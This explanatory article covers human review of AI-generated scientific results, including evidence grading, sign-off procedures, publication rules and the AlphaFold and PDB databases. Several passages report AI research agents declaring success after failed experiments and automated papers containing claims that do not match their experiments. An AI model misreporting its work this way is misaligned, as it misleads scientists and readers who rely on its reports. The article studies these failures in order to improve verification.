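# Human review before publishing AI-generated scientific predictions and their claims

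## What AI systems produce in science and what counts as proof

In human review of AI-generated science, someone with the right expertise examines a result and the words that describe it before either is published. For a single research paper, this is close to ordinary practice. It becomes contentious when one system releases a million predictions on the same day, or when a computer has already checked a proof line by line.

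Scientists first used AI mainly to predict things, such as the shape of a protein or the stability of a crystal. Systems built on large language models, the programs behind chatbots, now also propose drug treatments, analyse laboratory data, write complete papers and prove theorems, and some direct robots that run experiments. Checking has not sped up to match. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, describe a vast number of hypotheses that experts must still evaluate slowly by hand. Barnes (2026), in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, writes that an AI agent can produce thousands of lines of working scientific code in minutes, which a person may then need days or weeks to validate.

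### Five kinds of output

A computational output is anything an AI system or program produces as a scientific result without a new physical measurement. The simplest kind is a predicted structure or property. For example, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein model, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. A laboratory can test the prediction independently by measuring the real protein, for instance by X-ray crystallography, and comparing the two shapes. The comparison means little if the model was trained on that same measured structure. CASP, a prediction contest that has run every two years since the early 1990s according to RCSB PDB's *Guide to Understanding PDB Data*, avoids this problem by asking contestants to predict structures that nobody has yet published.

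A hypothesis from an AI agent is harder to define. An agent is a program in which a language model plans several steps, uses tools such as literature search, and adjusts to the results. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent system of the same name that looked for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. The system searched the literature, proposed that drugs might help if they made certain cells at the back of the eye better at swallowing waste, and listed existing drugs to try. People ran the experiments, and ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, performed best in the second round.

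In that experiment, the researchers added the drug to cells in a dish and measured how many fluorescent beads the cells swallowed. Robin had suggested using fragments of real light-sensing cells, but the researchers used beads because the laboratory had them. Robin's analysis found that the drug increased uptake 7.5-fold, while a human analysis found a 1.75-fold increase. A pharmacologist would react quite differently to the two numbers. For an independent test, another laboratory would repeat the experiment with its own cells and analysis. Even that would test only the effect on cells, and the hypothesis about the disease would still need testing in animals and then patients.

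Some systems produce a whole manuscript. The AI Scientist, from the company Sakana AI and university partners, generates an idea for a machine-learning study, writes and runs the code, and drafts the paper. Sakana AI reports that human reviewers gave one unedited manuscript scores of 6, 7 and 6 at a workshop of ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference, which put it above the average acceptance threshold. The team had submitted three manuscripts, and workshops have lower acceptance standards than the main conference. The organisers had given permission, and the team withdrew the paper as planned. The system works only in computer science so far, according to UBC's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026).

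Good review scores are not an independent test of an AI-generated paper, because reviewers mostly read the text. An independent test requires someone to rerun the experiments. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) offers a usable way to grade the evidence. Evidence is "reported" if it appears only in the paper, "artifact-observed" if an evaluator can inspect the code, logs and raw results, and "independently reproduced" only if the evaluator reruns the work under a specified protocol. An AI system's report that it reproduced its own work does not reach the top grade. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), an account of four attempts at autonomous research, supports this strict rule. Its agents declared success after experiments that had plainly failed, partly because they evaluated their results from their own summary files rather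 than the raw logs.

DeepMind's AlphaProof, which earned a silver-medal score at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, writes formal proofs in Lean, a language precise enough for a program to check that every step follows from the rules. This is called formal verification. The checking program is separate from the system that found the proof, so making the check independent takes almost no extra work. However, translating a problem from ordinary mathematical language into a formal statement can introduce errors, as Cornelio and colleagues point out, and the program then certifies a correct proof of the wrong theorem. An independent test therefore includes a person who compares the formal statement with the intended one. The method is also limited to mathematics, since the natural sciences have no agreed set of axioms from which to derive, for example, the effect of a drug.

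A robotic laboratory produces results that contain a new measurement. The clearest example is Adam, an early machine for studying yeast genes. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes how Adam represented competing hypotheses in logical form, chose experiments that would separate them, ran the experiments with laboratory robotics, and revised the probability of each hypothesis. Software still has to interpret the measurements, however, and can misread them, a concern critics raised about A-Lab, a robotic laboratory for new materials. King wants results that hold up across laboratories and implementations, not only when repeated on the same platform, where a faulty sensor would consistently produce the same error.

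### How far a claim has been tested

Experimental validation is a physical test whose outcome could have contradicted the prediction. A literature search for supporting papers does not count, and neither does an experiment that the researchers would have called a success whatever the result. The suitable test varies by field. In *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*, Cory-Wright lists mathematical consistency and repeatable experiments in physics, laboratory testing in biology, and clinical trials in medicine.

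Evidence status is the degree to which a claim has passed such tests. An imaginary drug candidate, compound K, illustrates the five degrees.

| Evidence status | What happens to compound K | What may be said |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted | A model ranks K first among 50,000 compounds for blocking a protein involved in kidney scarring. | "A model ranked K as the likeliest of 50,000 compounds to block this protein." |
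| Consistent with existing data | Researchers find that similar compounds block related proteins, and nothing published counts against K. | "K fits the published data on similar compounds. Nobody has tested it." |
| Tested once | One laboratory adds K to cultured kidney cells, which then make less scar protein than untreated cells. | "In one laboratory, K reduced scar protein in cultured kidney cells." |
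| Independently replicated | A second laboratory, with its own cells and its own batch of K, gets the same result. | "Two laboratories independently found that K reduces scar protein in cultured kidney cells." |
| Shown to work in use | In controlled trials, patients on K keep more kidney function than patients on a placebo, with acceptable side effects. | "K helps patients like those in the trials." |

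Animal studies, safety tests in a few people and then larger trials all fall between the last two rows, and each tests a new claim that has to start near the top of the table. An evidence status therefore belongs to a claim, not to a compound. Once the second laboratory confirms the result, "K reduces scar protein in cultured cells" is independently replicated, while "K helps patients" is still only a prediction. The table also leaves out the most common outcome, which is that K fails at some stage. If the second laboratory finds no effect, the claim's status has to go down, and anyone who quoted the first result needs a way to find out.

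Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, divides the scale more finely, into seven levels with permitted wording for each. Level 0 allows "AI proposed a possible mechanism or candidate", and level 6 allows a claim that the finding can support a drug or material in use. In between, Li asks separately whether a mechanism holds up under intervention and whether a regularity holds across conditions, two questions that the simpler table combines. Based on one author's reading of prominent cases, not a count, Li judges that much of the evidence from AI science systems sits at levels 1 to 3, while public language tends towards levels 4 to 6. The thresholds also vary by field. In mathematics, for example, a proof that a trusted checker accepts needs no replication.

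*Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a search may find no trace of a claim in the literature because the claim is wrong. An AI system's statement that an idea is new is therefore weak evidence that the idea is correct.

### Scores, signatures and claim drift

Many predictions come with a predictive score, a number that represents a ranking, an estimated property or the model's confidence. AlphaFold, for example, gives each position in a protein a confidence value between 0 and 100. A University of Texas teaching text warns that regions in the lowest confidence band may have no fixed structure.

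Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the observed rate of being right. Suppose the model gives K a score of 0.8. If the score is a well-calibrated probability, then about 80 of every 100 compounds with that score really do block the protein. Finding this out means testing a good number of them. Many scores make no such promise. Robin ordered its drug candidates through a tournament in which a language model acted as judge, and the winner of a tournament can still have a poor chance of working. And a perfectly calibrated 0.8 for blocking a protein says nothing about the chance of helping a patient. (Li uses "calibration" for something else, the fitting of a claim's strength to its evidence.)

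Sign-off means that a named person approves a result and its wording on the record before release and takes responsibility for both. Readers then know whom to ask when something turns out wrong, which they could not learn from a general statement that humans were "in the loop".

Claim drift happens when a supported claim becomes a stronger, unsupported one as it moves from model output to paper, press release and news. It can start long before the work reaches press officers and journalists, who are usually blamed for it. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) looks for drift inside automated research, and counts a claim as drifting if it is presented as supported but does not match its source, design or experiment. In one pattern, a system tests a replacement for a model but attributes the result to an addition to the original model. For AI-Scientist-v2, a version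 of Sakana AI's system, the reported drift rates range from 10% to 100%, depending on the task and the kind of mismatch. The rates vary too widely to give a typical figure, but they show that a draft can contain unsupported claims before any person edits it.

### Where a safeguard can act

A safeguard can apply to the result before release, to its wording, or to the label attached to it. Robin is a useful example for distinguishing the three.

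A reviewer or a checking program first examines the result itself for an error that should stop or change the release. With Robin, someone analysed the ripasudil data by hand and found a much smaller effect, 1.75-fold. The 2025 preprint, a version posted before journal review, still gives 7.5-fold as its main figure and puts 1.75-fold in a parenthesis. The check worked in the sense that a careful reader can find both numbers.

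The claims about the treatment became more modest between preprint and journal publication, while the evidence grew. The preprint's abstract announced "a novel treatment" for the disease (dAMD) and in the next sentence described ripasudil as a promising candidate. The developers' own post, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* by Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025), also had "novel dAMD treatment" in a heading. The evidence at that point was an experiment on cells. Nature published the work a year later, and the new abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it’s happening)* (2026), describes "promising therapeutic candidates" and efficacy in vitro, meaning outside a living body. Nature Asia adds the authors' statement that the treatments still need preclinical and clinical testing. Rodriques and colleagues report that by the time of publication the work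 included validation in primary human retinal cells. It is unclear whether referees, editors or the authors changed the wording.

Li distinguishes the literal claim from the implied one, which a title, a figure or a press release can create even when every sentence in the paper is defensible. Checking sentences one at a time will therefore not catch everything.

A label has to inform readers after the result is released, and it might state the evidence status, the score and the name of the person who signed off. King proposes that every scientific claim carry a machine-readable record of the evidence, the experiments, the remaining uncertainty, and which contributions came from people and which from machines. Barnes offers a six-level label, the PROOF Ladder, for numerical work done with AI agents. Its lowest level requires consistent, version-controlled files that a human has verified, and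 its highest requires a public archive, prompt transcripts and signed confirmations from independent researchers who regenerated the analysis. Barnes says explicitly that the ladder does not show that a result is true, and a team can reach the highest level with a reproducible mistake.

### Three views on prior approval

One view is that a named person should approve each result and its wording before release. Another favours bulk release, which means publishing large sets of predictions without a person examining each one, provided that scores and labels go with them. A third view is that machine checking where possible and open criticism after publication work better than prior approval.

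The three part on five points:

1. Do human reviewers find the errors in AI-produced research? If they mostly miss them, a signature adds delay and false comfort.
2. Does a proof that a program has checked still need a human reader, and for what?
3. Do readers understand predictive scores, or do they take a high number for a fact?
4. Do labels survive when people copy predictions into databases, papers and news stories?
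5. Can review keep pace with the volume? If it cannot, a rule that requires it will either hold back useful results or turn into a formality.

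## The case for approval by a named person before release

People who want prior approval tend to argue from responsibility first and accuracy second. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) leaves responsibility for correct arguments and complete citations "exclusively with the human authors", whatever tools they used. Similarly, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors says in *Use of AI by Authors*, part of its recommendations, that chatbots cannot be authors because they "cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity, and originality of the work". *How to Craft the Right Language AI Policy For Your Research Group* (Ntampaka, Burke-Spolaor and colleagues, 2026), written for astronomers, calls human ownership of a result "a higher bar than simply spot-checking and approving" it. The owner has to understand how the result was produced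 and be able to defend it.

None of the three documents requires sign-off. They all place responsibility on people, but someone who favours sign-off still has to show why the responsible person must act before release.

### Four arguments

A scientific claim needs someone who can explain it, correct it and bear the consequences of carelessness. A program cannot do this, so a person must. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, adds that AI tools are not legal entities and so cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright. The person who answers for a claim should examine and approve it before release, because nobody can honestly answer for work they have not examined.

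Accountability is a weak reason to require a named person's approval, because a company can also answer for a claim and can often pay for a mistake that a postdoc could not. Supporters can reply that readers need someone who can discuss a particular step in a proof. But a company could name a knowledgeable contact for a database of a million predictions without anyone having looked at each one.

**Experts see what automatic checks miss.** An automatic check tests only the object it receives, so it still passes if a definition is wrong or someone else has already published the result. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) cites a formal proof about fluid flow that used m+5 derivatives in an estimate where the text had m+4. In Lean, the proof-checking language, the lower bound of an empty set defaults to 0, which can make an undefined object look defined.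 The Leiden Declaration warns that models often fail to cite the human work they draw on, and it asks authors to look for that work.

The remaining premise is that experts catch such errors. The Declaration supports the argument but gives a reason to doubt this premise. It describes plausible but wrong AI arguments as hard to distinguish from correct proofs, and reviewers presumably face the same difficulty. The strength of the argument therefore depends on reviewers' actual error rates.

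**Corrections come late and reach only some readers.** If a claim spreads faster than its correction, it is easier to stop an error before release than to correct it afterwards. The Declaration's drafters object to companies that announce results in press releases and blog posts, often without a paper, before mathematicians can evaluate them. Published papers can need correcting too, as happened with the paper on A-Lab, the robotic materials laboratory.

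The Declaration gives no figures on how far corrections lag, and the case for prior approval depends on them because approval delays correct results as well. If a reviewer holds up a hundred sound predictions for a month to catch one bad one, whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what somebody would have done with the bad prediction.

**Some results could cause harm once public, even if they are correct.** Labels and scores don't prevent this, since a malicious reader can use accurate scores to choose which predictions to try. Nobody can recall results after release, so someone has to decide beforehand whether to publish them. The Declaration asks mathematicians to evaluate the ethical consequences of their research and, if necessary, to withdraw from harmful work.

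Of the four, this makes the strongest case for acting before release, because later criticism cannot undo the harm. But its scope is narrow, and it gives no reason to hold back a catalogue of harmless crystals. The person who can judge misuse is often not the person who can check a protein structure, so approval that covers both may need two people.

### A procedure for sign-off

Most rules require only that people review carefully. Eigner and colleagues in Hungary set out a procedure intended for bulk output, including the more than 700 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026.

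The claim is what the author states in the paper. The artefact is what a computer runs to check the claim, such as a formal theorem or a statistical script, and the verdict is the checking tool's result. A good tool gives a reliable verdict on the artefact, but no tool can establish that the artefact matches the claim.

One of their test claims, for example, is that the largest value of f(x) = xe⁻ˣ, for x from 0 upwards, is 0.37. The slope, (1 − x)e⁻ˣ, is zero only at x = 1, where the function equals 1/e, or 0.36788 to five places. So the claim is false if 0.37 means exactly 37/100, and true if the author rounded.

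The person states the claims and the conditions for accepting them, and the software freezes the list before any tool runs so that nobody can swap in an easier claim later. Published default rules settle ordinary ambiguities, such as whether the natural numbers include 0. If one reading of a claim could be true and another false, the software has to test both. The claim that the maximum is 0.37 therefore became two claims, one that it is exactly 37/100 and one that it is at least 0.365 and below 0.375.

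A tool qualifies as validated if it has documented behaviour, a validation record and version numbers, if the AI agent can see its complete output, including warnings, and if people know what its reliability rests on, such as formal proof or floating-point arithmetic with stated tolerances. Eigner and colleagues want the agent to run tools of at least two such types. The agent writes the code for each tool directly from the frozen claim, because translating one tool's code into another's would copy any misreading of the claim.

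In the test on 21 October 2026, Wolfram Language and Lean both refuted the exact reading and proved the rounded one. The Lean proof uses the fact that t + 1 ≤ eᵗ for every t. Setting t = x − 1 gives x ≤ eˣ⁻¹, and so xe⁻ˣ ≤ 1/e. MATLAB found the peak at x = 1 but could not prove that the function is never higher elsewhere, so its result stayed "inconclusive" for both readings. The procedure labels a claim "proved" only if it has a general proof or an exact certificate. A claim that has only held in some examples is labeled "checked on examples".

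An auditor, possibly another AI, then compares each artefact with its claim. The auditor sees only the source, the frozen claim and the final artefacts, so it cannot mistake the builder's reasoning for evidence. The audit has nine steps. In one, the auditor translates the code literally back into a sentence. In another, it changes one assumption or constant and runs the check again. If the check still passes when it should fail, the check does not depend on what was changed. For the 0.37 claim, the auditor might start the interval at 2 instead of 0, where the largest value is 2/e², about 0.27. If the check still reported a maximum near 0.37, it would not be using the interval.

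Each claim receives one of five verdicts: faithful, proof changed, statement changed, undecided or not proven. If several apply, the claim receives the worst one. "Statement changed" ranks as the worst because a reader would mistake the result for an answer to the author's question.

The person has to make the decisions below, at four points, but does not have to watch all of this. Eigner and colleagues ran only the tools on their example, so the entries in the last column from H2 onwards describe what would follow.

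| Decision point | What the person decides | For the 0.37 claim |
|---|---|---|
| H1, before the run | The claims, the conditions for acceptance, and any reading that a default rule must not settle | Accept the claim as written. Adding "rounded to two places" would have avoided the split. |
| H2, after the tools finish | Whether the readings are the ones the author meant | Choose the rounded reading, which is proved, or the exact one, which is false |
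| H3, after the audit | For each mismatch, whether to retry, accept it with a label, openly amend the claim, or stop | Send the check back if it used the wrong interval |
| H4, at the end | Whether to accept the verdicts, and what to change in the paper | Approve a final sentence such as "the largest value is 1/e, about 0.37" |

A "dialog report" records who decided what by listing the exchanges that changed the next technical step, the scope or a condition for acceptance. It counts the person's corrections of the AI and the AI's corrections of the person, and it quotes the person verbatim. It gives no overall "AI share", because a conceptual correction and several thousand lines of code can't sensibly be added together. In the example, it would record that the AI proposed the claims, that a person accepted them, and that a person chose the meaning of 0.37.

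The procedure is a good answer to one problem, the mismatch between a claim and its check, but Eigner and colleagues have not measured how many mismatches it finds or how much time it takes. The same AI also wrote the code for all three tools and the back-translations, so it could make the same misreading three times. The results would then appear to agree, and only a person who knew the intended meaning would notice the error.

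The procedure covers less outside mathematics. Eigner and colleagues describe a statistical version that runs an analysis in both Python and R. Matching results would show that the computation is right for that data and plan, but the plan could still be wrong. If a poor choice of analysis produced the 7.5-fold figure for Robin's eye drug, running that analysis in both languages would have given the same figure. The procedure also lacks steps for finding earlier work and judging harm, so a full sign-off would need to add both.

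### What the existing rules require

The Leiden Declaration began with a September 2025 conference of around 60 people from ten countries at the Lorentz Center in Leiden. A smaller group, convened by Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology, spent eight months on the text and published it on 2 June 2026. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it. An early copy of the Declaration's website lists 2,616 signatories, and the August 2026 paper *Banach lattices and phase retrieval* puts the number at around 3,000. The signatories do not necessarily agree on every duty. Gizmodo's *A new declaration warns AI could threaten the foundations of mathematics* quotes the Union's secretary general, Christoph Sorger, as saying he does not expect every colleague to agree with every sentence.

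The text makes 23 recommendations. Individual mathematicians should disclose their tools in a dedicated section of each paper, take responsibility for correctness, give credit only to people, and say openly when they cannot trace the sources of an idea. Professional organisations should insist on peer-reviewed publication, with press releases and blog posts only in a supporting role. They should also set standards for AI-produced results. Outside review before submission is one option these standards "might include", alongside a human description of the central arguments and formal verification.

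The Declaration is voluntary, and its drafters acknowledge that mathematicians have no recognised role in companies' decisions. There is some evidence that researchers can work under it. The *Banach lattices* team followed its protocols and reports a better understanding of the subject and closer relationships with colleagues, although this is one team's account of its own project.

ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations in January. Authors must disclose how they used AI in both the cover letter and the paper when they submit. Before submitting, they should also review and edit the AI's output and check its accuracy and validity. Journals may treat nondisclosure as misconduct in some circumstances. COPE has held since 2023 that AI tools cannot be authors and that authors must be open about using them, and publishers such as EDP Sciences have adopted its position. These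 rules establish who is responsible for an error but do not require any record of the checking.

Approval rules depend on authors disclosing their use of AI. ICMJE's *Editors' Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* warns editors that authors may not disclose it even when asked. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) treats covert use by authors who fear criticism from their peers as the outcome to avoid at all costs. A strict approval rule could make covert use more common, because some authors will hide it if disclosure brings an extra review and a month's delay.

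A research group can act earlier than a journal. The Chesapeake ML-Astro Research Group adopted a policy in early 2025, which Ntampaka and colleagues reprint, with five questions that a member must be able to answer "yes" before using AI output in research:

- Is the method secure enough?
- Would I stake my professional reputation on this output?
- Do I have the expertise to evaluate it critically?
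- Does it give me the right level of ownership of the work?
- Does it meet the rules of the place where I will submit it?

The question about expertise is probably the most useful, because it can stop someone who feels confident about a result they are not equipped to judge. Ntampaka and colleagues add that whoever runs the tool should verify its output themselves, because unrewarded checking otherwise tends to fall to junior researchers and women. They offer the policy as an example and accept that a laboratory that cares most about speed may reasonably choose less oversight.

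### Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives publishers a legal reason to review AI-generated text. Article 50(4) requires organisations to disclose that they used AI to generate or manipulate text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. This duty took effect on 2 August 2026. It does not apply if the text has undergone "human review or editorial control" and a natural or legal person holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

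The duty covers some scientific writing. Matters of public interest include public health and scientific developments that may be a subject of public debate, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). An AI-written press release about a new drug candidate would very likely count. In the Commission's examples, an AI-altered academic blog needs no label if it has passed internal peer review and the research centre holds editorial responsibility, but a self-published, AI-generated book on climate change needs one if no competent person has reviewed it.

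Academic peer review counts as human review, so a peer-reviewed article should normally be exempt. The Commission's examples don't include preprints, but careful review by the authors might be enough, since the guidelines call for a knowledgeable reviewer and don't require an independent one.

The Act also excludes AI systems that developers build and put into service solely for scientific research, along with their outputs. This exclusion probably covers a specialised protein model while researchers use its predictions in their work, but probably not a general chatbot that drafts the press release. The duty applies again once someone uses a research system's outputs for another purpose. All of this is somewhat uncertain, because the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

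Article 50(4) supports sign-off by a named person less than it first appears to. A company can hold the editorial responsibility, and it can publish contact details for a role or department instead of an individual's name. The exception also removes the duty to disclose, so a reader of a reviewed article may never learn that AI wrote it, whereas ICMJE wants authors to both review AI-generated text and disclose it. The label identifies where the text came from, not how good the evidence is, so Article 50(4) requires no label on a press release that calls an untested prediction a treatment if a person wrote it.

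### When a signature is only a rubber stamp

One objection to sign-off is that busy people will approve things without reading them. Under the Commission's guidelines, such approval does not count as human review. The guidelines require someone with relevant knowledge to deliberately examine the substance and, at a minimum, check the facts. A spell-check, a quick approval, or the mere existence of an editorial policy is not enough. Editorial control requires the authority to change or reject the text. If an AI system makes a substantive change after sign-off, the exception no longer applies.

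A scientific institution could test an approval by asking whether the named person examined the content, whether they could have refused, and whether the institution published the version they examined. It needs a record to answer these questions. The usual declaration in a paper doesn't help, because authors can sign it whether they spent a minute or a week on the review. In it, they typically name the AI tool, give its purpose, and state that they reviewed the output and take full responsibility.

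Eigner and colleagues disclose more about how their own paper was written. The AI system Claude drafted it from an earlier version, the software files and the test record, following a plan the first author had approved. The authors then reviewed and revised the draft. They have also archived the complete test record, but a reader of the paper still cannot tell what they changed in the draft.

Suppose a company wants to announce compound K, the imaginary drug candidate that a model ranked first among 50,000. One possible record reads "Approved, head of chemistry, 3 March". A better one attaches the exact text and lists what the head of chemistry did:

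- confirmed in the model's output that K's score is a ranking and not a probability
- found two earlier papers on similar compounds and added them to the references
- changed "blocks" to "is predicted to block", and deleted "treatment" from the headline
- did not check whether the model had trained on close relatives of K.

The last entry may be the most valuable to an outsider, because it marks where the approval stops.

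A record of changes still needs careful interpretation. Eigner and colleagues accept zero as a legitimate number of corrections, so one approval without changes doesn't show whether the reviewer read carefully. If the same reviewer approves 400 predictions in a row without changing a word, either the system is excellent or the reviewer isn't reading them, and the log alone can't show which. An AI system can also write a convincing review log as easily as it can write a paper. Timestamps and file fingerprints can show which version the reviewer opened and when, but not how closely they read it.

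Planted errors would be a better test of reviewers. Eigner and colleagues propose trying their procedure on claims whose correct verdicts are already known, and a laboratory could test its reviewers the same way by occasionally slipping in a prediction with a known mistake. A reviewer who signs that prediction has not reviewed it well enough, even if the log is detailed.

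## The case for releasing predictions in bulk with scores and labels

The AlphaFold Protein Structure Database held 241,070,489 predicted structures after its October 2025 update, according to EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database release notes*. A reviewer who spent one minute on each would need more than 2,000 working years to finish, and a minute is too short to judge a protein. Requiring sign-off for each prediction would in practice mean a much smaller database.

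Supporters of bulk release think a database limited to predictions that experts have had time to check would be worse. Nobody can tell in advance which obscure protein a laboratory will need next year, so the smaller database would leave out most of what people would have used. Wrong structures can lead laboratories to run useless experiments, but the few people misled this way would be outnumbered by those who would miss out on a good prediction if the whole collection were withheld.

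Supporters of bulk release also think users are better placed than a reviewer to decide what to trust. A biologist choosing which part of a protein to alter in a cheap experiment can risk relying on a doubtful prediction, but a company about to spend years on a drug should not. A reviewer who approves structures for everybody has to apply one standard to both, whereas a score and a clear label let each user set their own.

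### The AlphaFold database

Google DeepMind built the database with EMBL-EBI, a public bioinformatics institute near Cambridge. The first release, which EMBL-EBI dates to 22 July 2021, contained more than 360,000 structures from 21 species, including humans. By September 2022 the database held more than 200 million structures, covering nearly every catalogued protein.

*How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022) is DeepMind's account of how it decided to publish. The company consulted more than 30 outside experts in fields such as biology, biosecurity and human rights. It concluded that AlphaFold would not make it meaningfully easier to cause harm with proteins, and an internal review committee then endorsed the planned releases. People therefore approved the collection of predictions and its presentation before release, but they did not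 approve each structure individually.

The experts DeepMind consulted also persuaded it to keep and label low-confidence predictions, which it had considered leaving out. This makes sense because, if a prediction were missing, users couldn't tell whether the model had failed on that protein or had never been run on it. Someone who sees a low score at least knows to try another method.

Kavukcuoglu and colleagues knew of no misuse or harm when they wrote. This is only mildly reassuring, because a company hears mainly about misuse that somebody reports.

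Each entry page shows the predicted shape in three dimensions and colours every position by the model's confidence in it. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* (Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a redesign that adds more information to the page. One plot shows the model's confidence in the position of each part of the protein relative to the rest. A separate tab lists the protein's domains, the compact units that make up many proteins, with a quality score for each. Users can also get the alignment of related sequences that AlphaFold used to make the prediction.

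The written warnings are much less specific. As of November 2025, EMBL-EBI's *License and Disclaimer* calls the structures "predictions with varying levels of confidence" and asks users to interpret them carefully. It describes the data as "for theoretical modelling only" and says they are not a substitute for medical advice. The same wording applies to the best and worst structures in the database, so users have to look at the colours to tell them apart.

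Bertoni and colleagues count about 4.5 million users of the database's website and more than 18,000 downloads of proteome archives, files that hold the predictions for a whole species. Other biological databases and molecular graphics programs have incorporated the predictions. This demand is the best available sign that withholding the structures would have been a significant loss. The figures don't show how many users looked at the scores, or how often a wrong structure wasted someone's time.

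Upkeep has been a weak point. The database takes its list of proteins from UniProt, the main public catalogue of protein sequences, and Bertoni and colleagues acknowledge that it fell several years behind. The October 2025 update, version 6, added about 65.7 million entries and removed 39.3 million. The removals followed changes in UniProt and don't mean that anyone had found those structures to be wrong. Another 175 million entries, about 73% of the new total, received a version 6 label and updated descriptions but kept their version 4 coordinates, so for most of the database the version number doesn't show how old the prediction is.

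### A stricter rule for protein complexes

Many proteins work only when attached to others, and in March 2026 the AlphaFold Database added predictions of such complexes. This time it left out the doubtful ones. In *AlphaFold Database expands to proteome-scale quaternary structures*, Han, Tsenkov and colleagues predicted about 31 million pairs and looked for a cut-off that would separate real pairs from false ones.

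To choose the cut-off, the researchers took 1,968 experimental structures in which two copies of a protein form a pair, and 2,211 in which the protein occurs alone. They used structures released after September 2021 to reduce overlap with the model's training data. At the chosen cut-off, 86% of the predictions that passed were real pairs, and about a third of the real pairs failed. They then applied the cut-off and two further filters to about 23 million predicted pairs of identical proteins. About 7%, or 1.75 million, passed and went onto the website. They plan to release the full set as a bulk download.

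The 86% may not hold for those 1.75 million. By the test's figures, roughly one in ten of the proteins that occur alone also passed the cut-off. A smaller share of the full set passed all the filters, which suggests that the test proteins are not typical of it. This would not be surprising, because experimenters have mostly measured proteins that are easy to purify and handle.

Han and colleagues were more careful with pairs of different proteins, calling the predictions that passed the same filters "tentatively high-confidence". About 57,000 of 7.6 million passed, but pairs passed more often when the two proteins resembled each other. The cut-off had been set on pairs of identical proteins, so it may favour similar ones. The team plans to adjust the cut-offs before a later release.

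The labels are slightly confusing. The manuscript describes all 1.75 million released pairs as high-confidence, while the website sorts them into "very high-confidence", "confident" and "low-confidence". The last group has 342,738 entries, so the website labels about a fifth of the manuscript's high-confidence pairs as low-confidence. The website's labels are safer for a casual reader.

### Why the Protein Data Bank stopped accepting theoretical models

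Structural biologists had argued about how to publish predictions long before AlphaFold. The Protein Data Bank (PDB), founded in 1971, is the world's archive of experimentally determined structures, but for decades it also accepted theoretical models. These moved to a separate area on 1 July 2002, according to RCSB PDB, which runs the archive's American site. In August 2006, wwPDB, the international partnership that governs the archive, announced that it would stop accepting them from 15 October (*2006 News*, 2006).

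The decision came out of a workshop at Rutgers University in November 2005, where experimentalists and modellers agreed unanimously that the PDB should hold only structures "substantially determined by experimental measurements" (Berman, Burley and colleagues, 2006, *Outcome of a Workshop on Archiving Structural Models of Biological Macromolecules*). They admitted that the line is not sharp, because every structure in the archive is itself a model fitted to measurements, and some methods mix measurement with theory. The word "substantially" leaves room for such cases.

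One reason for the split was that computed models based on known relatives already far outnumbered the experimental structures. Another good reason, which the workshop report emphasizes less, was that many readers might have trusted theoretical models too much if they were in the same archive. *Continuous mutual improvement of macromolecular structure models in the PDB* warns that many users know little about how scientists determine structures and may treat whatever the PDB contains as the one true shape of a molecule.

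The workshop participants proposed a public portal for the models. Each model would come with its authors, date, method, a permanent identifier and an estimate of accuracy, both for the whole structure and for its parts. This is close to what the AlphaFold database did 15 years later. But the participants could not agree on how to estimate accuracy.

When the PDB stopped accepting predicted models, no archive for them was ready. Tauriello, Waterhouse and colleagues (2025) report in *ModelArchive* that models then ended up in undefined places and incompatible formats, without the information needed to reuse them. Keeping predictions out of the experimental archive protected its readers, but for some years the predictions were labelled worse than before.

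The Swiss group behind that paper runs ModelArchive, which has accepted new models since 2013. Depositors must say which molecules the model contains, describe how they made it in enough detail for others to repeat the work, and estimate its accuracy. Staff then check the record for missing information and for errors, such as a modelled sequence that does not match its stated source. They return faulty submissions for correction, but they do not reject a model because its confidence is low.

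This kind of human review can handle large numbers of models because staff check the description and leave users to judge the structure. By the end of 2024, the archive had 618,491 public models from only 279 depositors. Nearly all had arrived in large sets with a common format, so software could do much of the checking. However, a bad model can still have a complete and consistent record.

*Updated resources for exploring experimentally-determined PDB structures and Computed Structure Models* (Burley, Bhatt and colleagues, 2024) describes a site that brings experimental and computed structures back together, although their archives remain separate. The site marks experimental structures with a small flask icon and computed ones with a small computer icon, and users can choose whether a search includes the computed ones.

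### Evidence codes and reviewed entries

Databases of protein function had the same problem with words. The Gene Ontology is a shared vocabulary for what proteins do, which processes they take part in and where in the cell they occur. An annotation links one protein to one term, such as "chitinase activity", the ability to break down the tough material in insect shells, and includes a code for the kind of evidence.

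The code IEA ("inferred from electronic annotation") means that software assigned the term and no curator examined that particular annotation. A curator may still have approved the rule behind it, for instance that any protein with a certain sequence pattern belongs to a certain enzyme family. The software then applies the rule to millions of proteins.

ISS, "inferred from sequence or structural similarity", also depends on a computed comparison, but a curator has looked at the comparison for this protein and found it convincing. Neither code indicates an experiment on the protein itself. An annotation based on an experiment has a code such as IDA, "inferred from direct assay".

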